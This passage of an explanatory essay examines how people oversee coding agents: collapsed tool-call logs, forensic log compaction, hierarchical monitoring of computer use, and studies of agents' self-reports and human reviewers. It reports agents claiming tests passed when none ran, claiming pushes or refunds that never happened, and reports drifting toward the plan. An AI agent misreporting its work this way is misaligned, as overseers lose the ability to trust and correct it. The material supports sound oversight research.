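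Grouping has since spread to other kinds of call. In March 2026, Anthropic began to collapse reads and searches made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, into a line that names only the service. By May, Anthropic's *Interactive mode* gave "Called slack 3 times" as an example of the default line for MCP calls. If the example is taken literally, the line would look the same whether the agent had searched a company's chat three times or sent three messages to its staff, though the user may have had to approve the messages first. The website Amplifying, which searched a leaked copy of the program's source code, reports that the collapsing relies on a list of 489 tool names. Such a list sorts calls by tool, regardless of what each call asked for.

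When an outside developer wrote the undated patch *Show File in Collapsed Read*, Claude Code's collapsed lines still showed only a file count by default. The patch puts the names back. According to its description, Claude Code already showed the paths while the agent was reading but dropped them when the line collapsed, so someone watching live could see a name that someone who returned ten minutes later could not. The patch changes "Read 3 files" to "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". For more than three files, it shows the last name and the number of others, so if an agent reads a private key and then three harmless files, the line shows only a harmless file's name.

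Anthropic's more recent documentation describes collapsed results that open with a mouse click in the newer full-screen display, and a view that shows even less, with a one-line summary of all tool calls. Anthropic has moved toward showing more detail where a user has to approve something. On 30 October 2026, it changed the list of recently blocked calls so that users can't approve a call they can't read in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal is too short to show it (Anthropic, 2026).

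The change affected only what Claude Code displayed, not what it recorded. Sawers reports that the software kept full session logs on the user's own disk, so an outside developer was soon able to build claude-devtools, a free tool that reads those logs and reconstructs the detailed view.

The dispute is good evidence of what some developers want, but it is poor evidence of what anyone missed. Nobody on either side measured whether users caught more of the agents' mistakes when shown file names than when shown only counts. The people who comment on a display change are mostly those who dislike it, though at least one developer, who ran five or more agents all day, welcomed the reduced detail because he was too slow to follow them. Cherny's majority may include many who never looked at the file names.

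### Merging events without changing what influenced what

Security investigators had to shorten logs long before coding agents existed, and they found an objective rule for doing it. After a break-in, they use operating-system logs to trace backwards from a damaged file to find how the attacker got in, and forwards to find what else the attacker reached. These logs are enormous, so *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) proposed merging events, but only where this doesn't change the results of the tracing.

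A log can be treated as a graph. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each event is a timestamped arrow pointing in the direction information flows. For example, an arrow runs from a file to a process that reads it, and from a process to a file it writes. One node can have influenced another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second in chronological order.

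In the following invented log, a script prepares a summary that a mail program later picks up.

| Time | Event | Direction of flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Script writes `summary.txt` | script → `summary.txt` |
| 10:01 | Script writes `summary.txt` | script → `summary.txt` |
| 10:02 | Script reads `customers.csv` | `customers.csv` → script |
| 10:03 | Mail program reads `summary.txt` | `summary.txt` → mail program |
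| 10:04 | Script writes `summary.txt` | script → `summary.txt` |

The script read the customer list at 10:02, and the mail program opened the summary at 10:03. The script didn't write to the summary between those times, so no customer data can have reached the mail program through this file. A badly designed grouping rule would merge the three writes into "Script wrote `summary.txt` 3 times, 10:00–10:04". An investigator who saw only that line couldn't rule out a leak, because it would be the same if one of the writes had happened at 10:02:30, when the script could have copied customer data into the file.

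Software can, however, safely merge the writes at 10:00 and 10:01 into one entry that covers 10:00 to 10:01. Nothing flowed into the script between them, so the second write can't have carried any influence that the first did not. Nothing flowed out of `summary.txt` between them either, so no other program can depend on the first write alone. Tracing in either direction therefore gives the same result as before the merge.

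In simplified form, the algorithm goes through the events in order of time and does the following:

1. For a new event from A to B, look up the last entry of the same type from A to B.
2. Check whether anything has flowed into A since that entry.
3. Check whether anything has flowed out of B since that entry.
4. If neither has happened, extend the old entry to cover the new event. Otherwise start a new entry.

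The check is quick because the software only needs to look at the neighbours of A and B. Merging only reduces the example from five entries to four, but real programs often write to the same file in hundreds of small pieces with nothing in between. Xu and colleagues also offer a more aggressive version for processes that produce sudden bursts of events, which accepts some false connections in return for a smaller log.

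*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes two techniques that drop an event if the rest of the graph already implies the dependency it would add. They cut the number of records by a factor of between 4.6 and 19, and the paper proves that tracing stays accurate. As an illustration, a 19-fold cut would shrink the roughly 3,500 events that King and colleagues recorded in an average agent session to fewer than 200, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test their methods on agents.

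The merging rule never allows "Read 3 files", because each file is a separate node. *NodeMerge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows when grouping different files is reasonable. Many programs load the same set of read-only files every time they start. The system learns these sets from past logs and replaces each one with a single node, which made some logs up to 75.7 times smaller. A line such as "Loaded the usual 41 Python libraries" is also safe if the 41 are a fixed list that the reader can look up. A private key isn't on that list, so reading one would produce a separate line.

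Even a merger that preserves every dependency hides how often an event happened and how much data moved, unless the software adds a total. A process that sends a steady one-way stream to an outside server might leave one entry whether it sent a kilobyte or ten gigabytes. The graph also doesn't show which files are valuable. It would correctly keep the 300 removals from `runs` as separate arrows, since they concern different files, but it would do the same for thousands of worthless files in `build`, so an overseer would still have thousands of lines to read.

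The rule is also hard to apply to an agent's tool calls, because everything an agent reads goes into the model's context and might influence anything it does afterwards. Every read therefore counts as a flow into the agent. If the agent edits a file, reads a test result and edits the file again, the rule forbids merging the two edits. A strict reading would forbid merging any two calls, because even a successful edit returns a message to the model. A designer could reasonably treat a bare confirmation as carrying no information, which would allow consecutive edits to the same file to be merged into one line. But coding agents alternate between reading and editing most of the time, so merging would probably shorten their logs much less than it shortens the logs of ordinary programs.

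### Harm that only a group reveals

Some harms are easier to see when log entries are grouped. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $500 without approval, and the agent makes 21 payments of $480 to one supplier in a month. Each payment follows the rule, so a reviewer who checked the entries one at a time would pass them all. A combined entry, "Paid one supplier $10,080 in 21 payments", shows that someone should have approved the purchase.

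A count is useful here, though it was useless for call 41, because the harm lies in the number of payments. A reviewer who sees one payment gets the same display whether it is the only one or one of 21. "Made 60 payments" would still hide the pattern among the month's other bills, but grouping payments by supplier and giving a total for each would show it.

When Anthropic let its models operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, it had to look for misuse that may not be visible in any single action. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but thousands of automated clicks can be fraud. *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes the company's response. A language model summarises individual interactions, then combines those summaries into an overview of how someone is using the system. A human analyst can start from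 the overview and go down to the interactions behind it. The method can also reveal kinds of misuse that nobody listed in advance, which a filter for known categories would struggle to catch.

When logs are summarized in layers, each later layer receives only the summaries from the layer before it. If the first layer gives two different interactions the same summary, no later layer can distinguish them. For example, the summary "browsed several web pages" omits clicks on advertisements, and combining ten thousand such summaries won't recover them. The first layer therefore has to keep details that look pointless on their own, such as which site the agent clicked on.

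Grouping calls by what they affect can also help within a single run. Suppose, as before, that the agent moves the only backup of the results into `runs` at call 12 and deletes the folder at call 41. Grouping by command type would list the first call under "Moved files" and the second under "Deleted files", perhaps a dozen lines apart. Grouping by folder would put both on one line for `runs`: "backup moved in (call 12), folder deleted (call 41)".

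## Summaries that the agent writes about its own work

When an agent summarizes its own work, it writes a new account each time. It may mention or skip any step, and may describe steps that never happened. A grouped log line such as "Ran 6 shell commands" can also hide a deletion, but it is rarely false. Because it follows a rule that a designer wrote, it omits the same kind of information in every run, and readers who know the rule can tell what kind is missing.

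An agent that reports on its own work is also the system under review. In the invented clean-up run, the agent presumably deleted `runs` because it mistook the folder for leftover output, and the same mistake led it to write the reassuring report that it had cleaned up "build artefacts and temporary files". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that research on trust in automation has usually assumed that a designer chooses what the operator sees, such as an event log or a confidence display. That research offers little guidance when the automation writes the evidence about itself.

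### Four measures on a small run

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared an agent's stated plan, its log and its self-report. Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so they translated all three into sequences of six action types: READ (inspecting or searching files), WRITE (creating or editing them), EXECUTE (running commands, tests or builds), NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and sub-agents) and OTHER. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agent's prose.

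In this invented run, the agent departs from a three-step plan.

| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit `handler.py`, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | Opens `config.py`, opens `handler.py`, runs `rm -rf runs`, opens `config.py` again, edits `handler.py` | READ, READ, EXECUTE, READ, WRITE |
| Self-report | "I updated `handler.py` and ran the tests." | WRITE, EXECUTE |

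The omission rate is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. Let $L$ be the log, $R$ the report, and $M_R$ the set of logged actions that at least one claim in the report matches. Then

$$Om = 1 - \frac{|M_R|}{|L|}$$

Each claim can match at most one action. The claim about `handler.py` matches the last call, and the claim about tests matches none, because no tests ran. One action in five is covered, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

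Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A model reads the report and lists the action types it implies. The score is $F_1$, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) with recall (how much of the log the list covers). In the example, the model would list one WRITE and one EXECUTE. Both are among the log's five actions, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/5, and $F_1$ is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57. The EXECUTE counts as a match even though a reader would take it for a test run and the agent actually deleted a folder.

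Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan $P$:

$$Div(P,L) = 1 - \frac{LCS(P,L)}{|P|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. READ and WRITE occur in that order in the log, but no EXECUTE follows the WRITE, so LCS is 2 and divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If the agent had deleted `runs` after the edit instead of before it, divergence would be zero, because the deletion would have been counted as the planned test run.

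The repair index compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

$$Rep = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

The repair index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Here the report lists WRITE followed by EXECUTE, which fits the plan completely and scores 2/2. In the log, EXECUTE comes first, so only one of the two steps fits and the score is 1/2. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a repair index of 0.5.

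### How much of the log reaches the report

The real sessions come from a public corpus described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors are open-source developers who installed Entire.io, which records coding-agent sessions and stores the transcripts with the project's code. The release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used had 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories, with 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. By September 2026 the corpus had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In 41% of the sessions in this larger release, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, so a developer who didn't read that code would know the work mainly from the agent's messages. Baumann and colleagues warn that people who adopt such a tool early and publish their sessions may not be typical users.

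In the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable self-report, mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949, so on average a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is due to the reports being far shorter than the logs. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even "updated all twelve test files" gets credit for a single edit. In a session with 59 actions and four claims, omission could not fall below 0.93 even if every claim were accurate and well chosen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that some omission is inevitable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

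Mean recoverability was 0.202, and length limits this score too. A list of four correct actions would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. The reader in this test was also a model, and it was told not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer who reads "fixed the bug in `handler.py`" would assume that the agent had opened the file first. The study didn't test human readers, so it doesn't show how much a developer would have understood.

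The choice of message probably inflates omission as well. The study treats the last message of a session as the self-report but compares it with the log of the whole session. Developers often make several requests in one session, and the formula counts the earlier work as omitted even if the agent described it in earlier messages. The result fairly measures what a colleague would learn from the last message alone, but it underestimates what the developer had already read during the session.

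An overseer can infer very little from a report's level of detail about whether anything went wrong. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, and recoverability was unrelated to whether the agent had kept to its plan.

### Whether the missing steps matter

The omission rate gives every action the same weight. A report on the 60-call clean-up run that mentions only `rm -rf build .cache runs` has an omission rate of 0.98. A report that lists only ten files the agent opened has a lower rate, 0.83, but the researcher needs the first report.

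In the corpus, 1,148 calls (the 0.3% mentioned earlier) matched patterns for irreversible commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how many of these the agents mentioned. That number would be more useful to an overseer than the average over all calls, because most calls don't need to be reported. Agents may well mention a forced push more often than a file they opened, in which case the average understates how well their reports cover irreversible commands.

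Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to measuring whether the omissions matter. They had agents work on 37 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. Each session had four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record of the run, such as failed attempts, decisions and open risks. It discarded facts it rated as trivial and turned a sample of the rest into questions. A model then answered each question twice, once from the user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far, and once from the full record.

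The reader answered 52.0% of 4,799 questions correctly from the reports and 92.7% from the full record. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when the researchers asked them directly, so they had access to nearly all of this information when they wrote their reports. The reader had every report to date, so the missing information was not in an earlier one.

The gap also persisted when the agent succeeded. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug, the reader's last-stage scores were 57% from the reports and 92% from the full record. At that point, the researchers had just asked the agent to assess the remaining risk, which is more prompting than most agents get.

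The gap hardly shrank for important questions, which suggests that the agents were not mainly leaving out trivia. Two models independently labeled which questions in a sample would be relevant to a supervisor. On the 125 that both labeled relevant, the scores were 55% and 91%. In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent found that with certain custom user models, a password change followed by a visit from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this, so a developer who read them would have had no reason to ask about it.

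Mentioning a fact was often not enough for the reader to recover it. Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. One attributed 55% of the gap to facts that the report touched on without enough detail to answer the question, and 42% to facts it didn't mention. The other attributed 59% and 34%. For instance, one report mentioned a test with a fake `psql` (a database program) but not which two scripts the agent had written or what each one checked. Adding bare mentions to reports of this kind didn't improve the reader's score, but adding the supporting evidence raised it by about 19 points over the bare mention. An omission rate would not capture this difference, because it counts an action as covered once any claim refers to it.

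The full terminal history, which was about four times as long as the reports, raised the score from 52% to 74%. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, the score rose by roughly eight points. Telling that model which kinds of information to include made no detectable difference.

These figures are biased towards the full record, because a model wrote the questions from it and some ask for details that few supervisors would want. The 37 tasks were also not a random sample. Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement using a different company's model to write, answer and grade the questions, and found a gap of 40 points, compared with 41 originally. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, although again no people read the reports to supervise an agent.

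### Reports that lean towards the plan

Agents in the SWE-chat sessions often departed from their plans. Among the 2,646 sessions in which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan and a log, mean divergence between the two was 0.357, and agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Developers were equally likely to change the agent's code later whether or not the agent had followed its plan, so divergence was not a sign of bad work.

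Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was zero and 39% of sessions had a positive index, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On the fitted line, it was about 0.77 higher for a session with complete divergence than for one with none. Reports tended to follow the log when agents kept to their plans, but resembled the plan more than the log when agents abandoned them.

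Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and the repair index can't be positive. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked that the lengths of the three records don't explain the relationship, but this doesn't remove the effect of the formulas. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much correlation the formulas produce by themselves.

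The finding is still plausible. An agent that planned to run the tests but was diverted by a configuration problem could easily include the tests in its final report, because the plan is still part of the text it writes from. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not attribute any intent to mislead, and they say they can't determine the cause from their data. They also note that a report can follow the plan's order of steps and still describe the outcome correctly.

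### Claims that the log doesn't support

A report that invents a test run is a bigger problem than one that leaves it out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of agents' claims by hand against the logs. One agent wrote "All tests pass," but its log held only twelve reads and commands, and every command was a text search through test files, so it had not run any tests. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log showed only file reads, three edits and a status check. A third claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected the results of an automated build and read some files.

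Other claims were accurate, such as that of an agent that reported committing a merge resolution and had made the merge, edited the conflicting files, committed and pushed. Nearly a third of the 20,641 claims in the study concerned outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", rather than actions. Developers most need to check these claims, but can rarely confirm them from a log entry alone.

This study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the share of all claims that are unsupported. Matching rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. On the 99 hand-checked claims, the model agreed with the human verdict 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model was also more lenient, accepting 67% of the claims while the human check accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion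 from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported. The 64% that failed the human check can't be used as an overall estimate either, because the researchers deliberately drew the sample from across the model's different verdicts.

A better estimate comes from a later study of the same corpus, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions. One researcher compared the claims with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and a second verified the judgements. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or that went beyond what they established. The researchers didn't count a claim merely because it was untested. They also left out claims they couldn't settle, so the true share in this sample may be higher.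 Yang and colleagues caution that the 37% figure is not an estimate for the whole corpus.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the requested change never reached the pull request. In another, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it had tested the older version.

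An overseer can catch only some of these errors by looking up a claim in the log. Tools that link claims to log entries would expose the missing test run, because it has no entry. But a link from "Done" to a successful push would look like confirmation, and the developer would have to ask where the push went to catch the error. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent should state which version its claim is about, under what conditions it checked the result, and what it hasn't verified.

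Developers do catch some false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, introduced earlier for its case of a destroyed user database, covers 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 come from SWE-chat and the rest from public exports of another logging tool. Language models found 16,118 episodes in these sessions in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The paper classes 22.6% of these episodes as inaccurate self-reporting. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working, and the agent answered that all 10 items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column didn't exist.

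This percentage is a share of the problems that developers raised, so it doesn't give the share of reports that are false. It also leaves out false reports that developers believed, or noticed and worked around without raising them. Yang and colleagues started their collection of admitted errors from the same annotations, so the two sets of cases are not independent evidence.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents did not necessarily misreport more often, because the total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. The growth may also reflect a shift toward command-line sessions in the later months, since false reports are more common among episodes there (27%) than in code editors (20%). Within each setting, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

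In the admitted cases, users needed a median of three further messages to deal with the false report, and the agent's median recorded working time was under six minutes. Somebody had challenged the claim in those cases. Accepting a false claim could do much more harm, for example if a team believes that a security fix is live when the old version is still running.

Agents make similar claims outside programming. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer requests and a program then checked whether the database had reached the right state. One agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% and 47% of failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs. Advani identified these claims by word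 patterns in the closing messages, and the resulting labels agreed with human judgement in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

In telephone-service tasks, the figure was only 3% of failed runs. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the system independently and immediately correct an agent that wrongly announced a repair. Advani considers independent checking a promising defence but wants results from more settings of this kind before concluding that it caused the low figure, since only one of the three domains worked this way.

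## Whether reviewers find errors in traces: the experiments

Most human overseers have to find an agent's mistake in the trace, unlike the simulated customers in Advani's telephone tasks. The measurements described so far don't show how often people succeed, because language models read the traces. A few small experiments have asked people to judge agents' work that contained errors. The participants missed a large share of the errors, often while feeling sure of their judgement. The experiments give much weaker evidence about whether a more or less detailed trace would have helped.

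### Errors that got past a detailed trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The first examined how people use the normal trace in Magentic-UI, which describes each action in words, stores regular screenshots, and links actions to the matching ones. Participants ran three tasks at the same time. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file, and answer the question about annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

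Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12. Most of the recipe lists that were wrong were wrong because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

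In the single failure with the pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log in the interface listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant needed to see the cart itself. Showing the log line by default or in larger type would not have helped, because the line was false. Magentic-UI's trace describes actions in prose, so this line was closer to a self-report than to a harness's record of a tool call and its result.

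Many participants checked the agent's work in ways that were unlikely to find such errors. Four concentrated on the final result rather than the trace, and four checked further only if something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. Checking only suspicious output can catch an error that produces an absurd answer, but it misses an estimated ticket price. The resulting saving looks plausible, so the reader never opens the step where the agent made the estimate.

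The three failure rates include some participants who saw a problem but couldn't fix it or decided to accept it, so they don't measure how often participants missed errors. The study is good evidence that errors go uncorrected even when the interface offers plenty of detail. But the researchers tested only one version of the trace, so the study can't show whether the amount of detail was the cause.

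### Three shorter accounts

In the second study, participants reviewed runs that had already finished. They had to imagine that they had set the task, gone away and come back to an answer, which they then judged as correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Each answer came with one of three short accounts:

- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes and their order as arrows. A frame around several boxes marked repeated work, such as looking up reviews for six different hikes.
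- A cited text justified the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

The full Magentic-UI trace stayed open at the side in all three cases. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

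| Account | Wrong answers detected | Right answers recognised | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification's clear lead is weak evidence that the format helps, because each format was tested on different tasks. Each percentage in the first column is based on only two wrong answers. If all twelve participants caught an obvious mistake in one specification task and only three caught the mistake in the other, the total would be 15 even if the format had not helped them.

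Participants also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and turned to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Several found it hard to connect the specification to what the agent had done, and one said that "context is very torn apart". The format may have helped partly because it was unsatisfying enough that people checked the full trace. The researchers suggest testing whether this kind of distance from the process makes reviewers think harder.

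### Trust in a reasonable-looking process

Half the participants in the second study explained at least one wrong acceptance by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps followed logically from the plan, "so I would believe it is correct". Another thought the process was similar to what they would have done themselves.

This is a reasonable way to judge. Participants also relied on the process when they correctly accepted a right answer, and sometimes it exposed a wrong one. One participant saw from the sequence of decisions that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. But a sensible process only makes it unlikely that the agent took the wrong approach. It reveals little about whether the agent carried out each step properly, and a summary of the process usually leaves that information out. In the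 invented clean-up run, a reviewer would approve of all four plan lines because removing unused files is a normal part of tidying a repository, but the agent chose the wrong folder.

Just having evidence on the screen had a similar effect. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the supporting material, and one of them wrote that it covered every criterion they could think of. Yet several people didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had more than one. Six participants believed they had checked thoroughly on at least one task where they had missed information.

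It seems likely that a tidy account of the process encourages trust, but the size of the effect is unknown. The low detection rate for the flowchart, which emphasises the process most, fits this explanation, but it could also reflect harder tasks. The participants' own accounts are limited evidence, because someone who has hardly looked at a run can still call it reasonable when a researcher asks for a reason.

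### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace in a linked view. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the supporting text and screenshot and highlighted the relevant part. The comparison interface was close to the original Magentic-UI trace, with all its text and screenshots.

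Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface. Two answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks and interfaces, so this comparison is much fairer than the previous one. They allowed about five minutes per answer and let participants use the web freely.

The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand because no software existed yet to produce them. They followed the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

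Again, the counts below follow from the published percentages and averages. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Original trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected by mistake | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
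| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface because participants correctly accepted two more right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more of the agent's mistakes, though it may have helped them search faster.

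To compare measures with different units, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. With averages $M_1$ and $M_2$, numbers of observations $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a combined standard deviation $s$,

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right) \cdot \frac{M_2 - M_1}{s}$$

The term in brackets is a slight correction for small samples. For confidence after a missed error, the averages differ by 1.18 points and $s$ is about 1.34, so the ratio is 0.88. With 11 judgements on each side, the correction is 0.96, and multiplying the two gives a $g$ of 0.85. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

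| Effect of the linked checklist | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study is too small to show whether the checklist affects accuracy. The 41-second saving is also less certain than it appears in the paper's summary, because its interval includes zero.

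Only the interval for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 22 judgements as independent although they came from at most twelve people. The comparison is also one of several in the study, any of which could have produced a striking number by chance.

With those reservations, the last two rows of the results table show what may be the most worrying pattern. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were on average 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one. Low confidence was therefore some sign of an error, and an organisation could have used it, for example by asking a second person to check any answer accepted with low confidence. With the linked checklist, the difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed,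 since some were wrong and all were easy to see. One participant complained that a tick implies complete certainty.

Participants in this study referred to a reasonable process less often when they accepted wrong answers, but they may have made fewer such remarks because they didn't have to think aloud this time. Most checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal, for example, that the wrong prices had been added up.

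The setting may have hidden an advantage of the checklist. Participants could use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would narrow the difference in detection rates between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. In ordinary use, detection rates could therefore be lower with both interfaces, and the difference between them could be larger.

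### Finished code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger group on a simpler job. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: the code passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

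This experiment tests how people review finished code, not how they read an action log, and the display was the same throughout. It is relevant because reviewers had the requirements, the faulty code and a panel for running it, so hidden information does not explain any of the errors they missed.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first, but their average confidence hardly changed.

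One of the tasks was to add up the charges of a gym's members. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used distinctions of this kind to trace where people lost the defect:

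| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as running an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In most of these cases, a record of the reviewer's activity would look diligent. In five others, the participant had the output that proved the code wrong but didn't see what it meant. Showing more of the code could not help with these cases, but a better display could perhaps help with some of them, such as by listing requirements that no test had covered.

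Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the defects they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

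The type of defect mattered more than any of this. Nine of twelve people caught the refund error, but only one of twelve caught an error in a timetable function that merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends on these six defects, and a different set could easily have given 20% or 60%. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both the refund and timetable tasks.

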